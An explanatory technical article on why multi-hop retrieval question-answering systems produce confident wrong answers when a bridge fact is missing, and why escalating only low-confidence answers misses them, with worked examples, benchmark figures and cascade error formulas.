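# Confident wrong answers in multi-hop retrieval question answering, and why low-confidence escalation misses them

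## Multi-hop questions, retrieval and escalation by confidence

A retrieval question-answering system answers questions from a collection of documents. A search step finds passages that look relevant, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Large models and repeated searches cost money, so many systems first make one cheap attempt at every question and use a larger model or more searches only when that attempt has low confidence.

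Escalating low-confidence answers works as long as wrong answers tend to have low confidence. This is less likely to hold for multi-hop questions, which chain two or more facts. The first attempt can miss the connecting fact, and the model can supply one from its training instead. The resulting wrong answer can get a high confidence score, so it isn't escalated.

### One question, two hops

*RASER* (Li, Yan and Käfer, 2026), a paper about deciding when a question warrants a deeper search, uses the worked example "Who is the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author?" Answering it takes two hops. The first goes from the book, a study of Martin Luther, to its author, the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. The second goes from Erikson to his wife, Joan Erikson.

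Erik Erikson is the bridge entity, the named thing that links one hop to the next. The bridge fact is the statement that makes the link, in this case that Erikson wrote the book. The term "bridge entity" comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of a question asking for the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. The reader has to work out that this is Thom Yorke before looking up the date.

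A single search can easily miss the answer. The question contains the word "spouse" and a book title with "Luther" in it, and neither points to Erikson. A passage about the Eriksons' marriage need not mention Luther. When Li and colleagues ran the question, the top passages were about members of Luther's family, and none named the author. The model replied "I don't know", which is about the best outcome after a failed search, because any sensible router will detect it. If the model had answered "Katharina von Bora", Luther's wife, the failed search would have looked successful.

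In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) ties the difficulty to whether the question names the entity that the second hop is about, which can be checked by reading the question. If a question asks which of two named people was born earlier, a search with the question alone can find both pages. "What nationality is the director of Film X?" does not name the director, so the search has no name to match until another passage supplies it. The sentence that states the relation ("Film X was directed by ...") helps in this case. When Bacellar cut that sentence from the bridge passage and searched with the rest, retrieval of the second passage fell by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points.

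Such misses are common. In Bacellar's *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), a single plain search returned all the needed passages in its top five results for only 37.9% of questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark. The first attempt at this kind of question therefore usually works from incomplete evidence. The model may still answer correctly if it happens to know the missing fact, so the figure is not an error rate for answers. A system that fetches ten passages will also do better than one that fetches five.

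### The first pass and the routing rule

The first pass is the cheap attempt that every question gets. In Li and colleagues' system it goes like this:

1. Ahead of time, the system cuts the documents into passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.
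2. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
3. The system ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the question's, and takes the top ten.
4. It puts those ten passages and the question into a prompt and asks the language model for a short answer, or for "I don't know" if the passages do not contain one.

Some procedure then assigns the answer a confidence *c*, and the system compares it with a threshold τ that the operator has chosen:

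$$
\text{keep the answer if } c \ge \tau, \qquad \text{escalate the question if } c < \tau .
$$

Low-confidence routing escalates an answer only when its confidence *c* is below a threshold τ. A confident error is a wrong answer with *c* ≥ τ. The system keeps this answer without escalating it, so no later stage can correct it.

A system can escalate a question in several ways. It can hand the same passages to a stronger model, search again with new queries built from the first results, try a different index, such as the open web instead of a company's own files, or pass the question to a person. The choice matters because a stronger model that reads the same ten passages about Luther's family still can't connect them to Erikson unless it already knows who wrote the book.

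Li and colleagues use two forms of escalation, both of which add retrieval. PRUNE asks the model to propose up to two bridge entities, searches again for each, drops the weak ones and answers from the enlarged set of passages. For the Luther question, the model proposed Martin Luther and Erik Erikson, and answered Joan Erikson. IRCoT, in their simplified version, repeats a cycle of extracting one fact and searching again, for up to three rounds. In the batch that includes this question, the first pass used an average of 1,222 tokens, PRUNE 3,819 and IRCoT 4,315, so a needless escalation roughly triples token use.

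### Reading a confidence signal

A confidence signal is any number used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. The model can state its confidence as a percentage. The system can also use the probability the model gave to its own words, sample several answers and count how often they agree, look at the similarity scores from the search, or have a second, smaller model grade the answer. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) report that stated percentages have matched correctness poorly in comparisons, and that classifiers trained on a model's internal activations have done better. Li and colleagues' rule-based score for the Luther question was 0, so any threshold above zero would have escalated it.

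Four invented answers are enough to show how people judge such signals. Suppose τ is 0.7.

| Answer | Confidence | Right? | The rule's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | keep |
| B | 0.8 | no | keep |
| C | 0.6 | yes | escalate |
| D | 0.3 | no | escalate |

**AUC** is the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positives are the right answers. Pairing each right answer (A and C) with each wrong one (B and D) gives four pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except C and B, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A random signal would get 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

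A signal's AUC can depend heavily on whether the positives are answers that are right or answers that escalation would not improve. The two sets differ because some wrong answers stay wrong however far they are escalated. Moslem and Kelleher also describe routing papers that use "AUC" for the area under a curve of performance across cost budgets, which is a different quantity and can't be compared with a signal's AUC.

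**Coverage** is the share of questions whose first-pass answer the system keeps, here two out of four, or 50%. One of those two is wrong. Half would also be wrong if the system kept all four, so at this threshold a signal with a respectable AUC has not improved accuracy among the kept answers. Lowering τ to 0.5 keeps A, B and C, a third of which are wrong, and raising it to 0.85 keeps only A. A stricter threshold therefore does not always lower the error rate among kept answers. AUC averages over the whole ranking, so it does not measure accuracy at the one threshold in use.

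Of the two mistakes in the table, escalating C wastes some money on an answer that was already right, while keeping B gives the user a false answer.

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers scored 0.8, a calibrated system gets 80% right. The usual summary is expected calibration error: sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. With A and B in one bin, average confidence is 0.85 and half are right, a gap of 0.35. C and D average 0.45 with half right, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is therefore 0.20. (Four answers are of course far too few to estimate it in practice.)

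AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.75 but changes the calibration error. Calibration is also averaged over all the questions measured, so a system can look well calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident on multi-hop questions if easier questions make up most of its traffic.

**F1** scores the answers themselves, by word overlap with a reference answer. Precision *P* is the share of the given words that appear in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the given answer, and

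$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.
$$

The answer "Barack Obama" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3 against the reference "President Barack Obama", which gives an F1 score of 0.8. That seems fair. But "Erik Erikson" scores 0.5 against "Joan Erikson" because one of the two words matches, even though it names the wrong person. This weakness matters for bridge questions because a model that stops at the bridge entity can get partial credit. Exact match is stricter and gives 1 only when the whole answer matches the reference.

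### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on multi-hop questions comes from three collections built on Wikipedia. HotpotQA, from Yang and colleagues, has about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers read pairs of paragraphs and were told to write questions that needed both. In a hand-checked sample of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first; the others compared two things or combined facts in other ways. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database. It includes the chain of facts behind each answer, so one can check which fact a system missed.

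MuSiQue is smaller, at about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and is the hardest of the three to answer by luck. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built it because many supposedly multi-hop questions have a shortcut. One HotpotQA question asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without finding out who the author is. A system can lose the bridge fact and still answer such a question correctly, so a test full of them will make the system look safer than it is.

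To prevent this, Trivedi and colleagues built their questions from pairs of single-hop questions in which the answer to the first appears in the second. They deleted that answer from the second question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer it. For example, without the name, "Who is the spouse of Erik Erikson?" gives a model almost nothing to work from. Only 26.5% of the second-hop questions passed this test. They also kept the test questions' component facts out of the training set, and took distractors from paragraphs that support other questions so that a model couldn't identify the right paragraphs by their style.

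A model that could read only one paragraph, and so could not connect facts across paragraphs, scored 64.8 F1 (out of 100) on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue. Its MuSiQue score rose to 59.2 without the filter on pairs, and to 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. People scored 78.0 on MuSiQue, which gives some idea of the practical ceiling.

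Bacellar's retrieval tests are consistent with this. None of the 303 MuSiQue questions in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* named the entity that the second hop needed. A search with the question alone put the second passage in the top five for 64.4% of them, compared with 84.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 85.6% on HotpotQA. These figures cover only questions for which the first passage had already been retrieved. All of these results call for caution because Trivedi and colleagues' filters relied on models from 2021 and cannot stop a much larger model from reproducing an answer from its training data.

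### Where the design came from

The idea that a classifier should decline to answer when it is unsure is half a century older than language models. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the penalty-based version to Chow (1970), who weighed a penalty for declining against the penalty for a mistake. The field that grew from this is called selective prediction, and the term "coverage" comes from it. A cascade also uses a confidence threshold, but it passes questions that fall below the threshold to a more expensive model instead of declining to answer.

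Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied the design to paid language models in *FrugalGPT*, which *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls the original cascade for commercial model APIs. A small trained model scores each answer between 0 and 1. If the score is above the threshold for that step, the system returns the answer; otherwise, it calls the next model. The task in their case study was to guess from a headline which way the gold price was moving. The system accepted the cheapest model's answer if it scored above 0.96 and the second model's if it scored above 0.37, and sent the remaining questions to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every question and was 1.5% more accurate. At another setting, the saving reached 98%.

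Those results explain the design's appeal, but they come from tasks that suit it. Chen and colleagues tested it on the headlines, on whether legal sentences overrule an earlier case, and on reading comprehension. None of these tasks requires the system to search for a bridge fact, so an answer was unlikely to get a high score while missing one.

Moslem and Kelleher say that production systems now often combine cascades with routers that pick a model before any answer is generated. They recommend a pipeline with a cheap initial choice of model, a check on the answer, and a policy that accepts, refines, rejects or escalates it. But they note that most research still studies a single routing decision, and their summary table labels six of its 31 methods as cascades.

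## How a missing link becomes a confident wrong answer

A search that misses the bridge fact still fills the prompt with passages, and the model still has to write something. When Li and colleagues asked their model for the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author, it wrote "I don't know", but models often write a name instead.

### The Luther question, answered wrongly

The chain below is constructed to show how that happens. It did not come from a real system.

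1. As in Li and colleagues' run, the search brings up the Luther family. One of the passages is about Martin Luther's marriage.
2. The prompt gives no hint that the author is missing, since the model gets ten passages after a bad search just as it does after a good one.
3. The model needs an author before it can look for a spouse, so it takes Martin Luther. His name is in the title, he wrote many books, and most of the passages are about him or his relatives.
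4. The second hop then goes smoothly. Luther's wife was Katharina von Bora, and one of the passages states it.
5. The model answers "Katharina von Bora".

| Step | Correct chain | Constructed wrong chain | Support for the wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the book? | Erik Erikson | Martin Luther | none |
| Who was that person's spouse? | Joan Erikson | Katharina von Bora | a retrieved passage |

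The answer leaves out the false step. Anyone who checks the answer against the passages will find that Luther did marry Katharina von Bora, and an automatic checker will also find support for the marriage.

The search in this example fails rather badly because it never reaches the Eriksons. A gap is harder to spot when the passages cover both ends of the chain and lack only the middle. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) describes a question about the birth year of the director of the studio where an artist recorded a debut album. The search may return the artist's discography and some directors' biographies, which are all relevant, but not the fact that connects them.

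A little probability shows where the doubt goes. Let *q* be the question, *D* the retrieved passages, *b* a possible bridge and *a* an answer. The model's overall belief in *a* should add up every route to it:

$$
P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_b P(b \mid q, D)\, P(a \mid b, q, D).
$$

Suppose the model writes out its reasoning and settles on one bridge, $\hat b$. The probability it then gives to the words of the answer is only $P(a \mid \hat b, q, D)$. With invented numbers, say it gives Martin Luther a 0.3 chance of being the author, and Katharina von Bora a 0.95 chance of being the spouse if he is. If no other bridge leads to her, her overall probability of being the answer is 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29. A confidence signal based only on the final words would be 0.95, which is a fair estimate of how sure the model is about Luther's marriage but leaves out its doubt that he is the author.

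A signal that also covered the words of the bridge would pick up the 0.3. That helps only when the model's confidence in the bridge is low, which it may not be. Lathkar describes HotpotQA bridge questions that needed escalation even though three sampled answers agreed almost perfectly (0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1). The wording of the answer is no better a guide. Lathkar's text-based detector lowers its confidence score for phrases such as "I believe" and raises it for names and numbers, so a bare "Katharina von Bora" scores well.

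### Filling the gap from memory often works

Filling gaps from stored knowledge sometimes helps models answer correctly, which makes them harder to fix. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it helps. The study split 3,000 HotpotQA questions into 24,039 sub-questions and tested three fairly old models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered every sub-question under three rules: use only the passages, use the passages and its own knowledge, or answer without passages.

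In 42.3% of cases, the model failed on a sub-question when restricted to the passages but answered it correctly when allowed to use its memory. Elchafei and colleagues call this "evidence overridden" and count it as the main failure mode, but the figure is not an error rate, because the model ended up answering these sub-questions correctly. It suggests that preventing a system from using its memory would eliminate many right answers along with the wrong ones.

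One of their full questions had the opposite result. It asks for the national descent of the Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated, and the reference answer is Serb.

| Model | Passages only | Passages and memory | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Bosnian | Bosnian | Bosnian |
| GPT-4o mini | no answer | Bosnian | Serb |
| Llama 3 8B | no answer | Bosnian | The Grand Vizier |

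GPT-4o mini answered the question correctly from memory and declined to answer from the passages alone. When it could use both, it answered incorrectly. The question is partly to blame, because several grand viziers had the epithet *Hadım* ("eunuch") and the models may have chosen a different one. That would still be a bridge error, because the models would have identified the wrong man and then given a plausible nationality for him. Elchafei and colleagues did not report the models' confidence in these answers.

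### New Jersey instead of Rio Linda

A longer chain gives a wrong bridge more room to do damage. Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperProve*, describe a system that splits a question into sub-questions, answers them in order and uses each answer to steer the next search. They include a four-hop question that it got wrong:

| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
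| Correct | California | Samuel Brannan | Sacramento | Rio Linda |
| HyperProve | California | Francis J. Banfield | New York City | New Jersey |

The system got the first hop right. At the second, it accepted Banfield, an answer that Nguyen Phu and colleagues call plausible but unsupported. Each later step was sensible given that answer. The system wrote Banfield's name into the next sub-question and collected facts connected to him, which led to New York City and then to New Jersey.

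HyperProve has two defences against this kind of error, and both failed here. The first is a check after every hop, in which a language model may mark a sub-question as answered only if the retrieved facts and passages directly support the answer. Banfield passed this check anyway. The second is a fresh search at each hop, which adds at most ten new facts to the ten carried over so that the system can escape from a wrong neighbourhood. However, the search uses the rewritten sub-question, which by then contains the wrong name.

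The case is good evidence that later steps follow coherently from a wrong bridge entity. Nguyen Phu and colleagues do not say whether Banfield came from the model's memory or from a stray passage, and they did not measure confidence.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how often the check misses an error. HyperProve, running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, got 71.6% of 1,000 MuSiQue questions right, as judged by a language model. That leaves about 284 wrong. It marked at least one sub-question as unanswered in 123 of the 1,000 questions. Even if all 123 ended in wrong answers, the other 161 or so, more than half of the errors, came from chains in which the system had marked every step as answered. For four-hop questions, the same calculation gives at least 40 of 84 wrong answers.

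These figures are approximate because the accuracy is averaged over three runs. Some of the errors will also have come from a badly split question or a mistake in the final step, not from a missing bridge. Still, the check works much like a confidence threshold, since it reacts when the system detects a gap, and by these figures the system did not detect most failures.

### What unhelpful passages do to confidence

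Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested whether bad passages make a model less confident by controlling how many of the passages in the prompt were helpful. They used single-hop questions and open models of about 7 billion parameters. For the confidence signals based on agreement among answers, they sampled 16 answers per question.

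They scored calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a model that always reports 50% scores 0.25. These are some of the results for Llama on English questions:

| Confidence signal | No passages | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
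| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Similarity among answers (eigenvalue method) | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 |

For the two signals in the top rows, the error was higher with ten unhelpful passages than with none, and a single helpful passage brought it close to zero. Part of that improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a signal can have a low error just because the questions have become easy. A model that is always 100% confident and right 97% of the time has an error of only 0.03.

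The bottom two rows don't fit the pattern. Stated confidence was worst calibrated with no passages and improved when the unhelpful ones were added, while adding a helpful passage made the similarity score's calibration worse. So calibration suffers without a helpful passage for most signals that compare sampled answers, but we can't assume the same for other kinds of signal.

Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, and refusals changed a great deal. The counts below, per 100 questions, follow from the rates they report for Qwen2.5-7B:

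| Passages in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Ten unhelpful | 11 | 53 | 36 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 86 | 14 | 0 |

The unhelpful passages led the model to refuse about a third of the questions, but the number of wrong answers hardly fell. Most of the new refusals replaced right answers, while a router needs the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong.

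Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied only stated confidence, again in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With three passages from an ordinary search, the average calibration error across four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. Every model's error was highest on Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, where it ranged from 0.57 to 0.76.

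They then ran a controlled test. Each model answered once with only a correct passage, and again with two bad passages next to it, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to order. The bad passages either supported a wrong answer, or were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, or had nothing to do with the question. Liu and colleagues give results for two Llama-based models on Natural Questions, which is single-hop, and Bamboogle:

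- When the added passages contradicted the correct one, calibration error rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other. Average confidence stayed about level. The models picked a side and were as sure of it as if there had been no conflict.
- When the added passages were on topic or irrelevant, average confidence went up. The AUC of confidence as a predictor of right answers fell by 4.6% and 10.7% with on-topic passages, and by 8.6% and 15.7% with irrelevant ones.

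The second result is more worrying for multi-hop questions. Adding text that was on topic but didn't contain the answer made the models more confident, and the passages about Luther's family fit that description.

Neither study quite reproduces a missing bridge, though. Liu and colleagues always left the correct passage in for this test, and a single-hop question has no chain of facts to leave incomplete. Lathkar's experiments come closer because they add the facts of a chain one at a time.

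### Certain and wrong, despite knowing the answer

It would be natural to blame a confident error on ignorance: the model had never learned who wrote *Young Man Luther*, so it guessed. Models also make confident errors about things they know. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set out to find such errors in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, with no retrieval involved. Their procedure had three steps:

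1. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly again and again, as evidence that it knew the answer.
2. They asked the same questions after a short, harmless preamble. In one version a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test. Some answers now came out wrong.
3. They measured the model's certainty in those wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first word or word piece, its lead over the runner-up, and the spread of meanings among sampled answers.

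The threshold chosen for each measure was the one that made the fewest total mistakes on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it, so these errors don't come from a poorly chosen threshold.

Chat training made Mistral more confident in its errors. Under the child preamble, about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the chat-trained model's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Increasing Gemma 2's size from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters did not lower the probability it gave its errors, and sometimes raised it slightly.

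The confident errors also tended to recur. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two preambles overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Asking the model again and trusting a repeated answer may therefore miss some of these errors.

The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), separates errors by whether the model knew the answer and whether it was certain. To test the first distinction, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. Steering can bring out knowledge the model already has but can't add any. It removed up to 22% of errors on questions the model had seemed to know and less than 8% of the others, so the distinction appears to be real. They put the frequency of errors the model made with certainty, despite knowing the answer, at 9%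 to 43%.

Those percentages don't carry over to a retrieval system, because the prompts were chosen to provoke errors. They are still evidence that a model can have the bridge fact and give a confident answer that ignores it. A model that can name Erikson as the book's author can still confidently answer "Katharina von Bora", because ten passages about the Luther family are a much stronger distraction than a child's school project.

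All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026. The newest in any of the studies here are from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 family, which Lathkar tested for a paper dated April 2026. A stronger model will fill in more missing bridges correctly from memory, but these studies can't show whether the latest models are any less confident in the ones they get wrong.

### Three causes, and which of them a model could notice

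A missing bridge is only one way for retrieval to let a model down. Lathkar hand-sorted 200 HotpotQA questions on which ordinary passage search had scored lower than a system that searches a graph of linked facts:

| Cause | Share | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bridge | about 60% | passages on both entities, without the link between them |
| Wrong entity of the same name | about 20% | good passages about the wrong person, place or thing |
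| Missing specific value | about 20% | passages on the right entity, without the year or number asked for |

The model sometimes answers even when the passages lack the value the question asks for, such as a year, though this should be the easiest gap to detect. In one of Lathkar's examples, the question is when the university where a certain person taught was founded. The passages named the university but didn't give its founding date. The model answered 1876 with a confidence of 0.91, well above the threshold of 0.65, but the right answer was 1904. When asked separately how well the passages supported an answer, it rated them 0.78 out of 1.

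A missing link is harder to detect, since every passage can be relevant even when the set can't answer the question. Lathkar reports that models tend to rate such sets at 0.7 to 0.9, and concludes that a model can detect a missing value but not a missing link. That seems too strong. Li and colleagues' model detected that it couldn't answer the Luther question, and two of the three models declined to answer the grand vizier question when restricted to the passages. In both experiments, the prompt told the model what to reply if the passages were insufficient. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that detecting a missing link depends on the instructions as well as the passages.

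A wrong entity may be the hardest error to detect, because the retrieved passages are complete and consistent but about something else. Nguyen Phu and colleagues give the example of a question about when "the battle of the birthplace of the performer of III" began. *III* is an album by Stanton Moore, who was born in New Orleans, so the answer is the start of the Battle of New Orleans, December 14, 1814. A rival system, HippoRAG2, answered 1 September 1054, which the researchers attribute to matching on surface words such as "III" and "battle". That is the date of the Battle of Atapuerca, in which King García Sánchez III of Navarre died, so the system had probably retrieved passages about the wrong "III".

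A model can catch this kind of mistake only if some detail in the question clashes with the passages. Here "performer" should have ruled out a medieval king, but the clash can be much subtler. In another example from Nguyen Phu and colleagues, the question is where the San Diego urban area ranks within California, and the correct answer is third. A system called ChainRAG found two of the four passages it needed and answered "2nd". The researchers say it had used the city's rank instead of the urban area's. This wrong value came from the retrieved text, so an instruction to rely only on the passages would not have prevented the error.

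Lathkar's 60/20/20 split is the best breakdown available, but it is rough. With 200 cases, the largest share could be off by about seven percentage points either way from sampling error alone. The questions all come from HotpotQA, so they have two hops. More importantly, the sample contains only questions on which the graph search did better, so it leaves out errors that both systems made. A graph of linked facts is good at supplying links, so the sample probably also has more missing bridges than a random set of wrong answers.

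The split also does not account for confidence. If a missing value lowers a model's confidence more often than a missing bridge does, a low-confidence rule will escalate missing-value errors at a higher rate, and missing bridges will make up a larger share of the unescalated errors than of all errors.

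## What a low-confidence threshold catches and what it keeps

Low-confidence routing can escalate more than half of the wrong answers and still do worse than escalating questions at random, because its performance depends on how confident the model is in its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

### A thousand questions

Suppose the first pass gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 600 wrong, and 48% of the wrong answers have confidence above the threshold. The system keeps those 288 wrong answers and escalates the other 312. Suppose too that escalation repairs half of the wrong answers it receives and spoils no right ones. It repairs 156, so 556 answers end up right. (All of these numbers are invented.)

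The number of right answers that the rule also escalates can vary. In Case A, 70% of the right answers are above the threshold, so the rule escalates the other 30%. In Case B, only 40% are above it, so the rule escalates 60%.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 280 | 160 |
| Right answers escalated | 120 | 240 |
| All questions escalated | 432 | 552 |
| Right at the end | 556 | 556 |
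| Right after escalating as many at random | about 530 | about 566 |
| Wrong answers among those kept | 288 of 568 (51%) | 288 of 448 (64%) |

In Case A, 432 questions chosen at random would include about 259 wrong answers (60%), and escalation would repair about 130 of them. The low-confidence rule repairs 26 more. In Case B, the rule escalates 120 more questions than in Case A but repairs no more answers, which is about 10 fewer than random choice would repair for the same number of escalations.

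The confidence score in Case B carries information, but the rule would work better in reverse. Escalating the 448 answers above the threshold would repair 144 of them and bring the total number of correct answers to 544, about 10 more than escalating 448 answers at random.

In both cases the system keeps 288 confident errors, half of which escalation would have repaired. An operator who counts only repaired answers gets 156 either way and can't tell the two cases apart. Case B requires the model to be more confident when wrong than when right, and only experiments can show whether this happens on real multi-hop questions.

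### The cascade error formula

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, prove a formula that separates the effect of the signal from the effect of simply escalating more. For each question, let *D* be 1 if the system escalates it and 0 if not. Let $E_{\text{small}}$ be 1 if the first-pass answer is wrong, and $E_{\text{big}}$ be 1 if the escalated answer would be wrong. ("Big" can stand for any form of escalation, including another search.) The final answer is wrong when

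$$
(1-D)\,E_{\text{small}} + D\,E_{\text{big}} = 1 .
$$

Averaging over all questions gives

$$
\text{error} = e_{\text{small}} - \overline{D E_{\text{small}}} + \overline{D E_{\text{big}}},
$$

where the bars mark averages and each *e* is an error rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With *p* as the share of questions escalated, $\overline{D E_{\text{small}}}$ is therefore $p\,e_{\text{small}} + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{small}})$, and the same holds for the big model. Substituting both gives

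$$
\text{error} = (1-p)\,e_{\text{small}} + p\,e_{\text{big}} + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{big}}) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{small}}).
$$

The first two terms are the error from random escalation, and the covariances measure what the signal changes. In Case B, *p* is 0.552 and $e_{\text{small}}$ is 0.6. Since escalation repairs half of all wrong answers, $e_{\text{big}}$ is 0.3. The rest follows:

$$
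\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{small}}) &= 0.312 - 0.552 \times 0.6 = -0.0192 \\
\mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{big}}) &= 0.156 - 0.552 \times 0.3 = -0.0096 \\
\text{error} &= 0.4344 - 0.0096 + 0.0192 = 0.444
\end{aligned}
$$

That is 444 wrong answers and 556 right ones, as in the table.

The covariance between escalation and the small model's errors is negative because the escalated answers were wrong less often than the kept ones (56.5% against 64.3%). The formula subtracts this covariance, so a negative value adds errors. In Case A the covariance is +0.0528, so subtracting it reduces errors.

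The other covariance grows when the escalated questions are also hard for the big model, so shared errors reduce the benefit. Zellinger and Thomson say it is usually much smaller than the covariance with the small model's errors, which they call the "cascade error reduction". They use the cascade error reduction to explain an odd result on hard mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3 70B, but it made a better first stage in front of Qwen3 235B because it was better at detecting its own errors. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have helped it a little.

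This formula describes one threshold. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a version that averages the gain over random escalation across all escalation rates:

$$
\text{average gain} = a_{\text{small}}(1-a_{\text{small}})\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{small}} - \tfrac12\right) - a_{\text{big}}(1-a_{\text{big}})\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{big}} - \tfrac12\right).
$$

Here each *a* is a model's accuracy. Both AUCs measure how well the first-pass confidence predicts a correct answer, one for the small model and the other for the big one. A confidence score that only measures how hard a question is for all models can have a high AUC and still be useless for routing. In a simulation on mathematics problems, Bouchard set the confidence score's AUC at 0.9 for the first model's answers. Escalating by that score beat random escalation by 3.9 points when the score depended only on whether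 the first model was right, but did 1.1 points worse than random when the score mostly reflected difficulty shared with other models.

### Why rescaling the confidence doesn't help

Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate an overconfident model, divides the raw scores behind its probabilities by a constant *T*. For a confidence in a yes-or-no judgment, *T* = 2 turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.75, 0.67 and 0.55. These may be better estimates, but they are in the same order, so a system that can escalate only 552 questions will escalate the same ones as before.

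If τ stays at 0.7, the system will escalate more questions after this change. But raising τ to about 0.84 and leaving the confidences alone would escalate exactly the same questions.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence scores keeps the same answers at a given coverage. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the ranking and helped the most.

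Rabanser and Papernot also note an exception: temperature scaling can reverse the confidence ranking of two answers when a model spreads its probability over several candidates. Suppose the candidates for one question have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those for another have 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first question's top answer has the higher confidence, but with *T* = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question's answer now ranks higher. They found the gains from such swaps to be small.

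Calibration can also hide an inversion. In this invented example, a system gives every answer a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.6:

| Confidence | Single-hop answers right | Multi-hop answers right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| 0.6 | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but on multi-hop questions its more confident answers are right less often. With the threshold τ set at 0.7, it keeps 200 multi-hop answers, 120 of which are wrong.

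Recalibrating each type of question separately can fix this because it changes the ranking. The confident multi-hop answers drop from 0.8 to 0.4, below everything else. If the system can escalate only 200 answers, it now escalates those 200 and catches 120 errors. Under the old scores, it would have escalated 200 of the answers at 0.6 and caught about 80.

The recalibration method must be able to map higher scores to lower ones. Isotonic regression, a standard choice, never does this. It would give all 400 multi-hop answers the same confidence of 0.5, which still moves them to the bottom of the ranking but loses the difference between the two halves. The system also needs to recognise multi-hop questions, and someone has to label enough of their answers to show the inversion. Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking for this kind of problem more generally by training a second model to predict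 which answers are wrong. If that model predicts errors better than the system's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible.

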